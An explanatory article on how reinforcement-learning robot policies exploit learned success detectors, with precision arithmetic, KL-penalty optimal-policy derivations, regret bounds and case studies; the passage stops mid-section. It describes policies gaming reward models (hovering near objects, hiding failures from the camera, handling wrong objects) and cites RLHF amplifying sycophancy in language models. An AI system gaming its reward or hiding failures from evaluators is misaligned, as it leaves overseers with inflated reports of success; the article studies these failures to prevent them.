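# How policies exploit learned success detectors, and how to prevent it

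## What a learned success detector is and how a policy is trained on it

A success detector is a learned model that scores whether an image, video or other record of a robot's surroundings shows that a task is complete. Engineers use these detectors to train robots by trial and error without anyone having to check every attempt. The robot attempts the task, the detector scores the result, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to make high scores more frequent. But an attempt that the detector wrongly scores as a success earns the same reward as a real one. Researchers also call a success detector a success classifier, reward classifier, reward model or critic, although "critic" can also mean a network that predicts future reward.

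*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) includes a task in which a robot arm has to push a mug across a table until it stands completely within a coaster. A camera is pointed at the table, and the mug starts from a different place each time.

### States, policies and rewards

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, including where the mug, the coaster and the arm are and how they are moving. The robot receives only an observation, which in this task is an 84×84-pixel colour image. If the gripper hides the mug's far edge from the camera, the state still determines whether the mug is on the coaster, but the image does not show it. Most detectors also work from observations, so they give the same score to two states that look identical to the camera.

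A policy is the learned rule that chooses an action for each observation. Here an action is a small movement of the gripper. One attempt, from the starting position until the robot resets, is an episode (also a rollout or trajectory). The policy receives numerical rewards during or after the episode, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. This sum includes only the rewards, not the task itself. A policy that maximises it solves the task if the reward is 1 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise, but if a detector supplies the reward, the best policy is the one that reaches whatever the detector scores highest.

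An on-policy algorithm learns from episodes that the current policy has just produced, then discards them. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots this way, in 40 rounds of 126 new episodes each. New experience takes a long time to collect on a physical robot. Singh and colleagues built on an on-policy method that needed millions of samples. Their off-policy version, which reuses old experience, learned the mug task in 6,200 steps, or about 90 minutes of robot time.

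Off-policy algorithms repeatedly draw training data from a replay buffer, a store of records that each hold an observation, the action taken, the reward and the next observation. *PAKT* (Johannsmeier and Narang, 2026) uses two buffers for its assembly robot, one for human demonstrations and corrections and one for experience gathered during training, with each batch of 256 records drawn equally from the two. When a learned detector supplies the reward, an old score stays in the buffer even if someone has since corrected the detector. Singh and colleagues avoid this by computing the reward each time they draw a record instead of storing it.

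### Why people learn a detector at all

A short program could check the mug task if it had the coordinates of the mug and the coaster, but getting those coordinates is hard. Earlier projects put thermal cameras over fluids, motion-capture systems around objects and accelerometers on doors. Singh (2019) points out in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* that engineers have to repeat this work for every new task. A hand-built vision system can replace the sensors, but building it requires someone to solve the perception problem that learning from images was meant to solve.

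A programmed check is still sensible for some tasks. In *SERL*, a software package for training real robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) hand-wrote the reward for a circuit-board insertion task. The gripper holds the board rigidly, so the arm's position gives the board's position. *EXPO-FT (2026)*, a method for improving large pretrained robot policies, also uses a rule written separately for each task. The survey *Physical AI (2026)* gives an example of the limits of such rules. A program can compute the distance between two objects from their positions, but judging cleanliness requires other evidence.

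People, by contrast, can tell at a glance whether a mug is on a coaster, but training would require them to look very often. Singh and colleagues estimate that a typical training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, and *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) puts a single experiment at hundreds or thousands of episodes. In some real-robot training, a person does press a key to mark success or failure. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) replaced that keypress with a learned detector on three tasks (closing a drawer, picking up an apple and stacking a cube). Success rates rose during training, and the person had to step in less and less.

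### The basic loop

In its simplest form, training with a learned detector has four steps.

1. Someone collects images of the mug on the coaster and off it, and labels each one success or failure.
2. A training program fits a binary classifier to these examples, adjusting it until its output, a probability of success between 0 and 1, agrees with the labels as closely as possible.
3. The robot practises. The classifier scores the new camera images, and software turns each score into a reward.
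4. The reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy to earn more reward, and the robot practises again.

Step 2 minimises the sum of L(g(sₙ), yₙ) over all examples. g(sₙ) is the classifier's output for image sₙ, yₙ is the label, and L is a loss, usually cross-entropy, which grows steeply when the classifier is confident and wrong. For step 3, Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of the predicted probability as the reward. Other systems give a reward of 1 when the probability passes a threshold and 0 otherwise. The choice between these rewards affects how well the policy learns.

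Steps 1 and 2 happen once, while steps 3 and 4 repeat many thousands of times. A detector that isn't updated while the policy trains is called frozen. It was trained on images a person thought to collect, but it has to score images from a policy that keeps changing. Some methods therefore return to step 2 during training. For example, variational inverse control with events (VICE) keeps labeling the states the policy visits as failures and adding them to the classifier's training examples.

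### Two kinds of detector in use in 2026

Many robot projects still fit a small classifier for one task. Johannsmeier and Narang's detectors for inserting memory modules and other parts are typical. An operator drives the arm through short runs and holds down a button while the task is complete. Frames recorded with the button down are labelled successes and all others failures, which gives about 1,500 successes and 3,000 failures per task. A pretrained image network with fixed weights converts the wrist-camera pictures into features, so only a small network on top of it needs training, for 100 optimisation steps. The detector is then frozen, and the policy earns a reward of 1 when the predicted probability of success exceeds 0.85. Johannsmeier and Narang fit a separate detector for each task because success looks so different across tasks.

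*LAMP (2026)*, a method for training robot hands, uses a similar classifier, which takes a front and a wrist view and ends the episode once the predicted probability of success passes 0.90. The same threshold determines the success labels for evaluation. A success rate measured this way is reported success, meaning success according to the detector. True success has to be measured independently of the detector, such as by a person, a sensor or the simulator's record of object positions.

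General reward models can judge a new task without a new classifier. They build on vision-language models, which are large pretrained models that take images or video together with text. The user supplies a recording and an instruction such as "push the mug onto the coaster". In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a general reward model on more than a million trajectories, including failed attempts, from 21 types of robot. It estimates progress and the probability of success for every frame. Lee and colleagues trained RoboReward on 45,000 scored episodes to grade finished episodes from 1 to 5. A user can also skip the robot training and ask an off-the-shelf vision-language model whether the task succeeded.

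The outputs of these models are easy to confuse. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 methods in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* and found that the word "reward" was used for success probabilities, completion percentages, preferences between two attempts and forecasts of future reward. A preference for one attempt over another doesn't show whether either succeeded.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

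Suppose a robot early in training attempts the mug task 1,000 times and gets the mug onto the coaster 50 times. Suppose also that the detector correctly labels 90% of the successes and 90% of the failures.

| | Detector scores success | Detector scores failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug on the coaster | 45 (true positives) | 5 (false negatives) | 50 |
| Mug not on the coaster | 95 (false positives) | 855 (true negatives) | 950 |
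| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The detector is right in 900 of 1,000 episodes, an accuracy of 90%. But its precision, the share of episodes it labels successful that really are, is only 45 out of 140, or 32%, so about two thirds of the rewarded episodes are failures. The reported success rate is 14%, while the true rate is 5%. Precision is low because 950 of the episodes are failures, so even a low error rate produces many false positives. If the robot succeeded in half its attempts and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be 90%. The error rates may well change, though, because training also changes what the policy's failures look like.

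Unlike all these figures, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on where one sets the threshold between success and failure. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. The table's example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one success and one failure, and the AUROC is the share of them in which the success scores higher, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

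An AUROC depends on both the detector and the attempts it is tested on. *TOPReward (2026)*, which derives rewards from a vision-language model without further training, reports 0.930 for Robometer on 279 recorded attempts. In their CriticHack experiments, Luo and colleagues measured 0.850 for Robometer on a simulated robot's attempts to open a drawer. Robometer's scores may separate successes from failures better on one robot than on another, so a figure from someone else's robot is weak evidence about one's own.

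For yes-or-no verdicts, FailBench uses balanced accuracy, the average of the detector's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, where 0.5 is again chance. Across 2,197 attempts from 14 sources, the best of 13 detectors reached 0.77, or roughly one wrong verdict in four. On assembly tasks, where success can depend on whether two parts actually made contact, none got above 0.60. Navasardyan and colleagues also found that the models tend to give a verdict of success when the evidence is ambiguous, which is the worse direction to err in for a reward. The survey of 114 methods includes a test of whether newer models can pick which of several attempts at a task came closest to completion. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the right attempt the highest score at least three quarters of the time, against less than half for a random pick. That is useful for sorting recordings, but picking the best attempt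 is easier than rewarding every attempt correctly.

### Exploitation and two other training failures

A policy exploits a success detector when training makes it reach false positives more often because they are rewarded. Singh describes a robot that had to push a green object onto a red marker. The policy learned to move the arm in a peculiar way that made the classifier output a success probability of 1.0 while the object was still off the marker. The classifier's training examples included no failures of that kind.

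A policy exploits a detector only if the detector wrongly rewards a larger share of failures after training than before. If the detector wrongly rewards one failure in ten both before and after training, the policy has not exploited its errors. Showing exploitation therefore requires counts of these errors from before and after training, and an independent measure of success.

Training can also fail because the reward is too flat to learn from. For example, a detector might give 0.02 to every image until the mug stands squarely on the coaster, and then give 1. Those scores are correct, but a policy that never reaches the coaster by chance gets no signal about which way to push. Comparing predicted progress with actual progress helps distinguish this problem from exploitation. *SOLE-R1 (2026)* presents a reward model that reasons in text about video, and makes this comparison in experiments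 that trained robots from scratch on 40 tasks with a model's predictions as the only reward. With general-purpose models such as GPT-5, failed runs mostly combined high predicted progress with low actual progress. With SOLE-R1, failed runs more often had low values for both, which the paper calls "signal-limited".

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? (2025)* proves a related result for language models. If the reward barely differs among the outputs that a model is currently likely to produce, a standard family of training algorithms improves the model extremely slowly, however accurate the reward is. Making a detector stricter to remove false positives can therefore slow training if the detector then rejects almost everything the policy currently does.

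In the remaining case, the detector is accurate but the goal it measures is badly chosen. In one comparison, Singh and colleagues rewarded a robot for bringing its gripper close to a target position, when the task was to drape a cloth over a box. The distance was measured correctly throughout, but the gripper went straight to the target and the cloth did not end up draped. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails (2026)*, a language model wrote a reward that gave 0.02 for every forward step in a simulated task. The agent walked in circles collecting this reward and solved the task only about 5% of the time.

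Learned detectors can inherit the same fault from their labels. If the person who labelled the mug images counted any mug touching the coaster as a success, a detector that learns this rule accurately will reward a mug that hangs half over the edge. Researchers often call this reward hacking too, but it needs a different fix, because more labels made under the same rule will only teach the detector the wrong goal more exactly. One can tell the two problems apart by showing a person a sample of the highest-scoring episodes together with the labelling rule. If the person says the episodes don't meet the rule, the detector is producing false positives. If they meet the rule but the outcome is still not what anyone wanted, the rule needs rewriting.

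## Why training finds the detector's mistakes

As the mug example showed, a fairly accurate detector can give most of its rewards to failures when successes are rare. Training then makes high-scoring failures more common. It can also take the robot into states unlike any in the detector's training images, where the detector may give almost any score.

### Few successes, many false rewards

Suppose 1% of a new policy's episodes succeed, and the detector catches 95% of successes and wrongly passes 2% of failures. Out of 10,000 episodes, the detector rewards 95 of the 100 successes and 198 of the 9,900 failures. About 32% of the rewarded episodes (95 of 293) are real successes. The mug detector had the same precision with much higher error rates, because the robot succeeded five times as often.

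Precision is pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), where p is the policy's success rate, t is the share of successes the detector catches, and f is the share of failures it passes. With the same t and f, precision is about 5% when one episode in 1,000 succeeds, 84% when one in ten does, and 98% when half do.

Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to precision at the start of training. *OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested automatic judges of software agents that operate phones and computers, using 1,409 recorded attempts, about half of them successful. One judge, a vision-language model that looked at the last two screenshots, had a precision of 85.5% and caught 70.9% of the successes, so it passed about 12% of the failures. If an agent succeeded in only 1% of its attempts and the judge's error rates stayed the same, its precision would be about 6%.

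The same thing happens when language models train on answers that pass an automatic check. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that the more attempts a model needed to produce a passing answer to a maths problem, the more often that answer was wrong. Needing many attempts suggests that the model rarely solves the problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that retrying until an answer passes can't raise the chance of a correct answer above the checker's precision, however many attempts the model makes.

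Low precision doesn't necessarily teach the policy the wrong behaviour. Suppose camera noise causes the 198 false positives, regardless of what the robot did. Successes then earn 0.95 on average and every kind of failure earns 0.02, so the rewards are noisy but still favour the task. Now suppose all 198 occur because the detector counts every mug leaning against the coaster's edge as a success. Leaning the mug earns 1 every time, slightly more than putting it on the coaster, and the policy already leans it about twice as often. Both cases have the same error rates and precision, but the policy can earn more by repeating a failure than by succeeding only in the second.

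### Training changes which failures occur

The 2% false-positive rate is an average over the failures of one policy. In the leaning-mug case, the detector accepts the 2% of failures in which the mug leans against the edge and rejects all the others. If training raises the share of leaning-mug failures to half, the false-positive rate becomes 50%, although the detector hasn't changed. An error rate measured on a fixed set of recordings describes the policies that produced those recordings.

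False negatives tend to become rarer instead, because the policy earns less from outcomes the detector wrongly rejects and so produces them less often. Which kind of error does more damage overall depends on how the score becomes a reward.

### States unlike the training data

The detector's training loss measures only its errors on the labelled images, so its output for an image unlike any of them is a by-product of fitting those examples. For instance, a very simple detector might use only the distance the mug has moved. Suppose the coaster is 30 cm away and every labelled failure stopped short of 20 cm. A curve that rises from 0 to 1 at around 25 cm fits all the examples perfectly, but it also gives a score near 1 to a mug that has slid past the coaster to 60 cm. A deep network's errors are harder to predict, but they arise for the same reason.

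McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, showed this in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a small doorway. The true reward was for staying in the inside room. They trained reward models on comparisons between pieces of a policy's behaviour, froze them, and used them to train new policies from scratch. The original policies had mostly stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room, and the reward models wrongly gave high rewards to some states there. Some of the new policies did better than the originals, but almost as many earned nearly no true reward.

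McKinney and colleagues found a related problem with a simulated running robot. They let the original policy practise for between 1 million and 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons the same. More practice made the original policy better but made new policies trained on the frozen reward model worse. With 8 million steps, most of the comparisons showed good running, and the researchers suspect the reward model learned too little about the poor running a new policy starts with. If that is right, a detector trained mostly on a skilled policy's attempts may train a new policy poorly, even if it judges skilled attempts well.

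### The best policy under a KL penalty

Some training methods limit how far the policy can move from where it started. A KL penalty does this by charging for the difference between the two policies' behaviour. For a policy π and a starting policy π₀, the KL divergence is

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log(π(τ)/π₀(τ)),

where the sum runs over all possible episodes τ and π(τ) is the probability that the policy produces that episode. It is zero when the two policies behave identically and positive otherwise. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

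E[r(τ)] − β KL(π‖π₀),

the average score minus β times the divergence. A small β makes moving away cheap, so 1/β measures how strongly training optimises the score.

The best policy for this objective has an exact formula:

π*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z.

Each episode's new probability is its probability under the starting policy times a factor that grows exponentially with its score, divided by Z. Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's episodes, which makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

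To see why this policy is best, take logarithms and rearrange the formula into r(τ) = β log(π*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(τ) turns the objective into

β log Z − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*. Dymetman (2026) gives essentially this argument in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the same formula with calculus. Dymetman traces the formula to control theory in the 2000s, well before people used it for language models. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets it as updating a belief, with π₀ as the prior and the reward as new evidence, which would make a false positive misleading evidence.

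For a whole class of outcomes, such as all episodes in which the robot moves the wrong mug, one adds up the probabilities of its episodes. If the class starts with frequency p₀(c), its new frequency is

p(c) = p₀(c) × M(c) / M,

where M(c) is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting policy's episodes in that class and M is the same average over all its episodes. Luo and colleagues use this form for robot outcomes.

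When optimization is weak, 1/β is small and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. The ratio M(c)/M is then close to 1 + (mean score of the class − mean score of all episodes)/β, so a class grows exactly when its mean score is above the overall mean, even if it scores lower than the successes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived this condition in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to explain why language models trained on human preferences can agree more often with users' false beliefs.

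Under strong optimization, whether a class of outputs becomes more common depends more on its highest scores than on its mean score. Shapira and colleagues show that a few rare outputs with very high scores can reverse the direction of change. A type of failure that usually scores low but occasionally scores 0.99 may become less common at first and then more common as 1/β increases.

### A worked example

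Suppose 10% of the starting policy's episodes are successes, which the detector scores 0.8. Another 10% are failures that look like successes, such as pushing the wrong mug onto the coaster, and these score 0.9. The remaining 80% are other failures, which score 0.1. For simplicity, every episode in a group gets the same score.

At 1/β = 3, successes have a weight of 0.1 × e^2.4 = 1.10, look-alikes 0.1 × e^2.7 = 1.49, and other failures 0.8 × e^0.3 = 1.08. The total is 3.67, so successes make up 1.10/3.67, or 30%. The table also gives the results if look-alikes score 0.7 instead. Other failures make up the rest in each case.

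| 1/β | Successes (look-alikes score 0.9) | Look-alikes (score 0.9) | Successes (look-alikes score 0.7) | Look-alikes (score 0.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 16% | 18% | 17% | 15% |
| 3 | 30% | 41% | 37% | 27% |
| 10 | 27% | 73% | 73% | 27% |

When look-alikes score 0.9, the success rate first rises and then falls. At the start, the mean score is only 0.25 because most episodes are low-scoring failures. Successes and look-alikes both score far above the mean, so both replace other failures, which raises the mean. Successes become more common until the mean reaches their own score of 0.8, near 1/β = 5, when they make up about 35% of episodes. Beyond that point, look-alikes replace them. The mean score rises throughout, from 0.63 at 1/β = 3 to 0.87 at 1/β = 10, so someone who watched only the detector would see steady improvement.

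When look-alikes score 0.7, the detector ranks every success above every failure, so its AUROC on the starting policy's episodes is 1. Look-alikes still more than triple, from 10% to about 33% near 1/β = 5.5, and don't fall back to 10% until 1/β is about 22. A failure can therefore become more common even when the success rate is rising and the detector's ranking is perfect. Luo and colleagues later tested this effect on robots.

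If a detector outputs only 0 or 1, raising 1/β without limit in the formula removes every episode that scores 0 and leaves the others in their original proportions. In the leaning-mug case, the best policy in that limit puts the mug on the coaster in 32% of episodes and leans it against the edge in the other 68%. Its success rate is therefore the same as the detector's precision calculated earlier.

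### Low average error and high regret

Regret is the gap in true value between the best policy that training could have found and the one it did find. Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, found that a low training error does not guarantee low regret. Two later papers, both on language models, help explain how regret can be high when training error is low, and what it takes to bound that regret.

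*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. Good outputs have a true reward of 0 and bad ones −1, but the learned reward gives bad outputs a positive score. Suppose this score is 1 and the starting model produces a bad output once in 1,000 times. The mean squared error of the learned reward is then only 0.004. But at 1/β = 10, the formula multiplies the odds of a bad output by e^10, about 22,000, so 96% of outputs are bad. Checking the starting model's outputs may not reveal the problem, because a random sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones.

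Dandapanthula and colleagues also prove an upper limit on regret, counting the KL penalty as part of a policy's value. In the notation used here, regret is at most

(1/2β) × coverage factor × variance of the reward error.

The variance is measured on the labelled data. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't increase it, which makes sense because the best policy stays the same. The coverage factor is large if some outcome is much more common under the trained policy, the ideal policy or certain policies between them than in the labelled data. A small error therefore limits regret only if the data includes enough of the outcomes that training might make common.

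*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) bounds the gap between a policy's average learned reward and its average true reward. This gap is at most C times the reward model's root-mean-square error on its training data. C depends on the ratio of each outcome's frequency under the policy to its frequency in that data. It is the square root of this ratio's average over the policy's outcomes.

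The worked example with look-alikes at 0.9 illustrates this bound. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the detector's training data comes from the starting policy. The detector's root-mean-square error on that data is about 0.30. At the start, the average score is 0.25 and the true success rate is 0.10, a gap of 0.15. At 1/β = 10, the gap is 0.60. The detector's error on its training data hasn't changed, but C has risen from 1 to about 2.5, so the bound allows a gap of up to 0.75.

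The bound requires C to be finite, so the policy must never produce outcomes that have zero probability in the detector's training data. If a robot reaches a new kind of state, this condition fails and the bound gives no limit. The detector may still be right there, but we can't determine that from its training error.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula multiplies starting frequencies, so an outcome that starts at zero stays at zero. Real training, however, also creates behaviour the starting policy never showed. An update that makes one arm movement more likely changes network weights that also affect what the robot does in other situations. The robot may then reach a new state that the detector rewards, such as a mug wedged under the gripper. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as only a first approximation when training changes the whole policy network. The starting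 policy's episodes can help predict which existing failures are likely to become more common, but they can't rule out new ones.

The formula also assumes that the policy can replace any episode with any other. A robot can't choose where someone puts the mug or what noise the camera adds, so it can't select the episodes in which luck produced a false positive. Some outcomes can also replace only each other. If a robot always picks up one of two cubes, more wrong-cube episodes mean fewer right-cube episodes, so the comparison should be between the scores for the two cubes.

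Finally, the formula describes the best policy for the objective, not how training gets there. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, a common family of training algorithms, in a simplified setting with one input and no KL penalty. In the simplest version, an outcome's score pushes its probability up in proportion to both how common the outcome already is and how far its score is above the current average. A wrong reward for a very rare outcome therefore has almost no effect at first. The paper's guarantee covers only a limited training time, and the starting probability it allows shrinks exponentially as that time gets longer. Rare false positives may therefore do little harm in a short run but a lot in a long one, which is consistent with the example in which a bad output grows from 0.1% to 96%.

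Shang and colleagues also prove that training can get stuck for an arbitrarily long time on outcomes with middling rewards if these start out more common than the best outcome. In the second version of the worked example, successes eventually replace the look-alikes that score 0.7. If the look-alikes started out more common than successes, a real run might keep producing them for much longer than the formula predicts.

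A KL penalty doesn't reliably prevent training from going wrong either. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) studies a basic policy-gradient algorithm and points out that the policy can improve substantially only if the penalty is weak. A penalty that weak also lets the best responses become much rarer during training, and it counteracts this strongly only after their probability has fallen exponentially.

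## Recorded cases in robot learning

A policy exploits a success detector when training makes the detector's false rewards more common. Many papers report detectors giving high scores to failed robot attempts, but far fewer show that training increased these errors. A low success rate after training isn't enough to show exploitation. Singh and colleagues, for instance, got 0% true success on three real tasks with a plain classifier, but a reward too flat to learn from could also explain that result. The evidence is much stronger when the detector's scores rise during training while true success stays low.

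### Rising scores with no true success

In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. For the reward, Qwen3-VL, an open-weight vision-language model, judged from the video and the task description whether each attempt had succeeded. Across five training runs the average reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. Every reward was therefore a false positive, and false positives became more frequent during training.

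Qwen3-VL often gave the reward too early, for example when the arm had only picked the object up. To measure this, Gumbsch and colleagues cut successful demonstrations into clips that started at the beginning and ended at different steps. On a task where the arm moves a can to a target location, the model accepted every clip that ended in success, but also 26.1% of the clips that ended before success. That figure covers only premature acceptance, because clips from successful demonstrations don't show the mistakes a policy makes while learning, such as dropping the can or handling the wrong object.

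A second vision-language model then rewrote the task instruction until the detector made fewer mistakes on the demonstrations. On the can task, the new instruction cut the false-positive rate on these clips from 26.1% to zero, but the detector now recognised only 68.8% of the successes. Policies trained with rewritten instructions generally succeeded more often. The detector's weights and the learning algorithm did not change, so the false positives had probably held the earlier policies back. The simulated tasks were also learnable, since policies trained on the simulator's true reward reached peak success rates of roughly 60% to 80%.

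The same comparison gave a similar result on a physical arm that had to put a lid on a pot. With the original instruction, the detector produced frequent false positives, and the policy ended up substantially weaker than with the rewritten instruction. This run is less conclusive than the one with the nut, because a weaker policy doesn't by itself show that the false positives became more common.

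### General-purpose and specialised models on 40 tasks

*SOLE-R1* allows a much broader comparison, with experiments on 40 tasks that included opening drawers, pressing buttons and picking up cans. Six tasks used physical arms and the rest ran in four simulators. The policies learned from scratch, without demonstrations or success labels.

The SOLE-R1 model is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, trained further on robot videos. At each step it receives the instruction, camera frames and its previous progress estimate. It writes a short account of what has changed, then gives a progress score from −100 to 100, which the software scales and uses as the reward. The researchers compared it with GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a Google model trained for reasoning about robots) and seven specialised reward models, including Robometer and RoboReward.

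Policies trained with SOLE-R1 reached at least 50% true success on 24 tasks, compared with 7 using GPT-5 and 5 using Gemini. The specialised models produced almost no success outside Meta-World, one of the simulators. In Meta-World, policies trained with Robometer, RoboReward and a third model, ReWiND, had success rates above 40% on four tasks.

To find out why runs failed, the researchers plotted perceived success against true success for each task. Perceived success is the highest progress the reward model predicted during an episode, averaged over the final policy's episodes. True success is the highest true reward, averaged in the same way. In most failures with the general-purpose models, perceived success was high but true success was low. In SOLE-R1's failures, both were usually low. In those cases, the policies hovered near an object, tapped a handle repeatedly or kept regrasping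 without moving anything.

The plot shows only the final policies. If a model gave high progress scores to random movements from the start, its tasks would appear in the same part of the plot even if the policies had not exploited it. The researchers attribute the high scores to behaviour that the policies found during training. This is plausible, but confirming it would require the scores of the untrained policies. Perceived success also depends on the highest prediction in each episode, so one badly overrated frame is enough to raise it.

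The researchers also watched 100 rollouts across the different methods and assigned each failure to a main type of error.

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing a brief contact or change of state | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Uncertainty about an object's state in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Credit for an appearance that usually goes with success | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
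| Reporting a success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The first three errors recurred in all the models. A latch may release between two frames, for example, or the gripper may hide whether a part is fully inserted. SOLE-R1 usually gave low scores in these cases, which made its reward hard to exploit but also withheld credit for useful steps. When it did reward an appearance, such as a gripper close to a handle, the score usually stopped at moderate progress. In the third and fourth errors, the model rewards something that hasn't happened. Together they account for 24% of SOLE-R1's failures, 60% of GPT-5's, 58% of Gemini 3 Pro's and 56% of Gemini Robotics-ER's. If the 100 rollouts are the total for all methods, each model's percentages are based on a few dozen cases at most.

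The comparison wasn't fully equal. SOLE-R1 received images from an external camera and a wrist camera, including the first frame of the episode. GPT-5 and the Gemini models received only the external view, from the current and previous steps. The researchers chose this setup because it gave those models the best results on 10 simple tasks, but it left them without a close view of the grasp. On the physical arms, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro gave scores to only 10 of the 20 frames in each episode, and each result came from a single training run. The rival models all date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors.

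Other details of the set-up make the gap more convincing. An episode counted as a true success if the robot met the condition at any moment, so lifting a cube counted even if the arm then dropped it. Even by this generous count, true success was near zero in the runs the researchers call exploitation. The researchers also prompted the Gemini models to give conservative estimates when the images left doubt, yet in more than a third of their failures, the models reported a success that hadn't happened.

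### Training without real failures

SOLE-R1's training videos include many failures. In simulation, the researchers interrupted expert demonstrations with random actions, so that the arm might miss an object or drop it after grasping it. They couldn't do this with existing videos of real robots, so they played parts of those videos backwards to show progress being undone.

To test whether the interrupted demonstrations mattered, the researchers trained another version without them but kept the reversed videos, then repeated the policy training with the same settings. More of the failed runs now had high predicted progress but low true success. The policies learned to hover near objects, line things up without finishing the task or hide a failure from the camera, although the effect was usually weaker than with GPT-5 or Gemini.

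Every frame in a reversed video comes from the original demonstration, so these videos can teach a model that a cup is moving away from its target, but not what a cup looks like after it has fallen over. This may be why they didn't adequately replace failures caused by wrong actions.

Removing the general training data on spatial relations and changes over time also increased exploitation. Removing the written reasoning instead made predicted progress flatter and noisier, and more runs failed because the reward gave the policy too little signal to learn from.

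### What the detectors mistook for success

The recorded errors involve states unlike the training data, near-misses, incomplete views, wrong objects and irrelevant features of the scene. These categories overlap. For instance, a cup just above a table may be both a near-miss and hard to judge from one camera.

Singh's classifier was fooled by an arm movement missing from its training data, an example of an error on an unfamiliar state. The SOLE-R1 version trained without interrupted demonstrations had a similar gap in its data.

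Near-misses can mislead a detector even when the scene is ordinary. Lee and colleagues describe several errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 in scoring real robot attempts from 1 to 5. In one, the arm had to put a toy monkey on a yellow towel. The final frame showed the monkey held above the towel, but the model gave the attempt a 5. The detailed description of the video that the researchers then requested included the gripper placing the toy on the towel. Qwen3-VL's premature rewards for picking up the can are similar, because picking it up is also a step in a successful attempt.

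Incomplete views can cause a different mistake. *SOLE-R1* reports that general-purpose models mistook a hidden object for a lifted one and a nearby gripper for a completed grasp. One of the Gemini errors that Lee and colleagues catalogue may have a related cause. The arm had to pull out a drawer, but the gripper fell to the right of the handle and the drawer stayed shut. The model again gave a score of 5 and described the fingers closing around the handle and the arm dragging the box backwards. Lee and colleagues suggest that it filled in a typical sequence of events from partial visual evidence.

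The model also underrated success. When the arm opened the drawer, the model gave a score of 2, and its description ended with the gripper about to grasp the handle. Training on such scores can reduce a policy's reward when it succeeds, in addition to rewarding it for failures.

Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm on both tasks with three sources of reward, starting from the same pretrained policy. They measured true success over 20 trials.

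| Source of reward | Monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The robot could learn both tasks when a person gave the rewards, so Gemini's scores were probably the main obstacle. But these success rates alone don't show that the policy exploited those scores, because Gemini's low scores for real successes could also have slowed learning.

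On Lee and colleagues' benchmark of 2,831 recorded episodes, Gemini's average error was 0.906 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.665 for RoboReward 8B. That difference looks small compared with the gap in the monkey task. An average error includes both overrated failures and underrated successes, and it doesn't show which failures a policy could learn to repeat.

The evidence about irrelevant scene features is weaker. SOLE-R1 became more sensitive to camera angle and surface texture when its general training data was removed. Gumbsch and colleagues found that some of their best instructions described a blue stick as red, apparently because of visual artefacts near the gripper. Both results suggest that a detector's output can depend on details that don't matter to the task, but neither shows a policy learning to produce such details to get reward.

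### Wrong objects during online training

The Robometer paper gives evidence that a detector can reward the right action on the wrong object during training. Liang and colleagues used a real arm on a cluttered table to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. The starting policy, a large pretrained model called π₀, succeeded in 20% of attempts. They kept π₀ fixed and steered the arm by training a smaller policy to choose the noise from which π₀ generates its actions.

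The reward model supplied the rewards and also determined when an episode ended as a success. With Robometer, this happened when the predicted probability of success exceeded 0.6. With RoboReward, it happened when the score reached 5 out of 5. An episode that did not reach its model's threshold within 240 steps ended as a failure.

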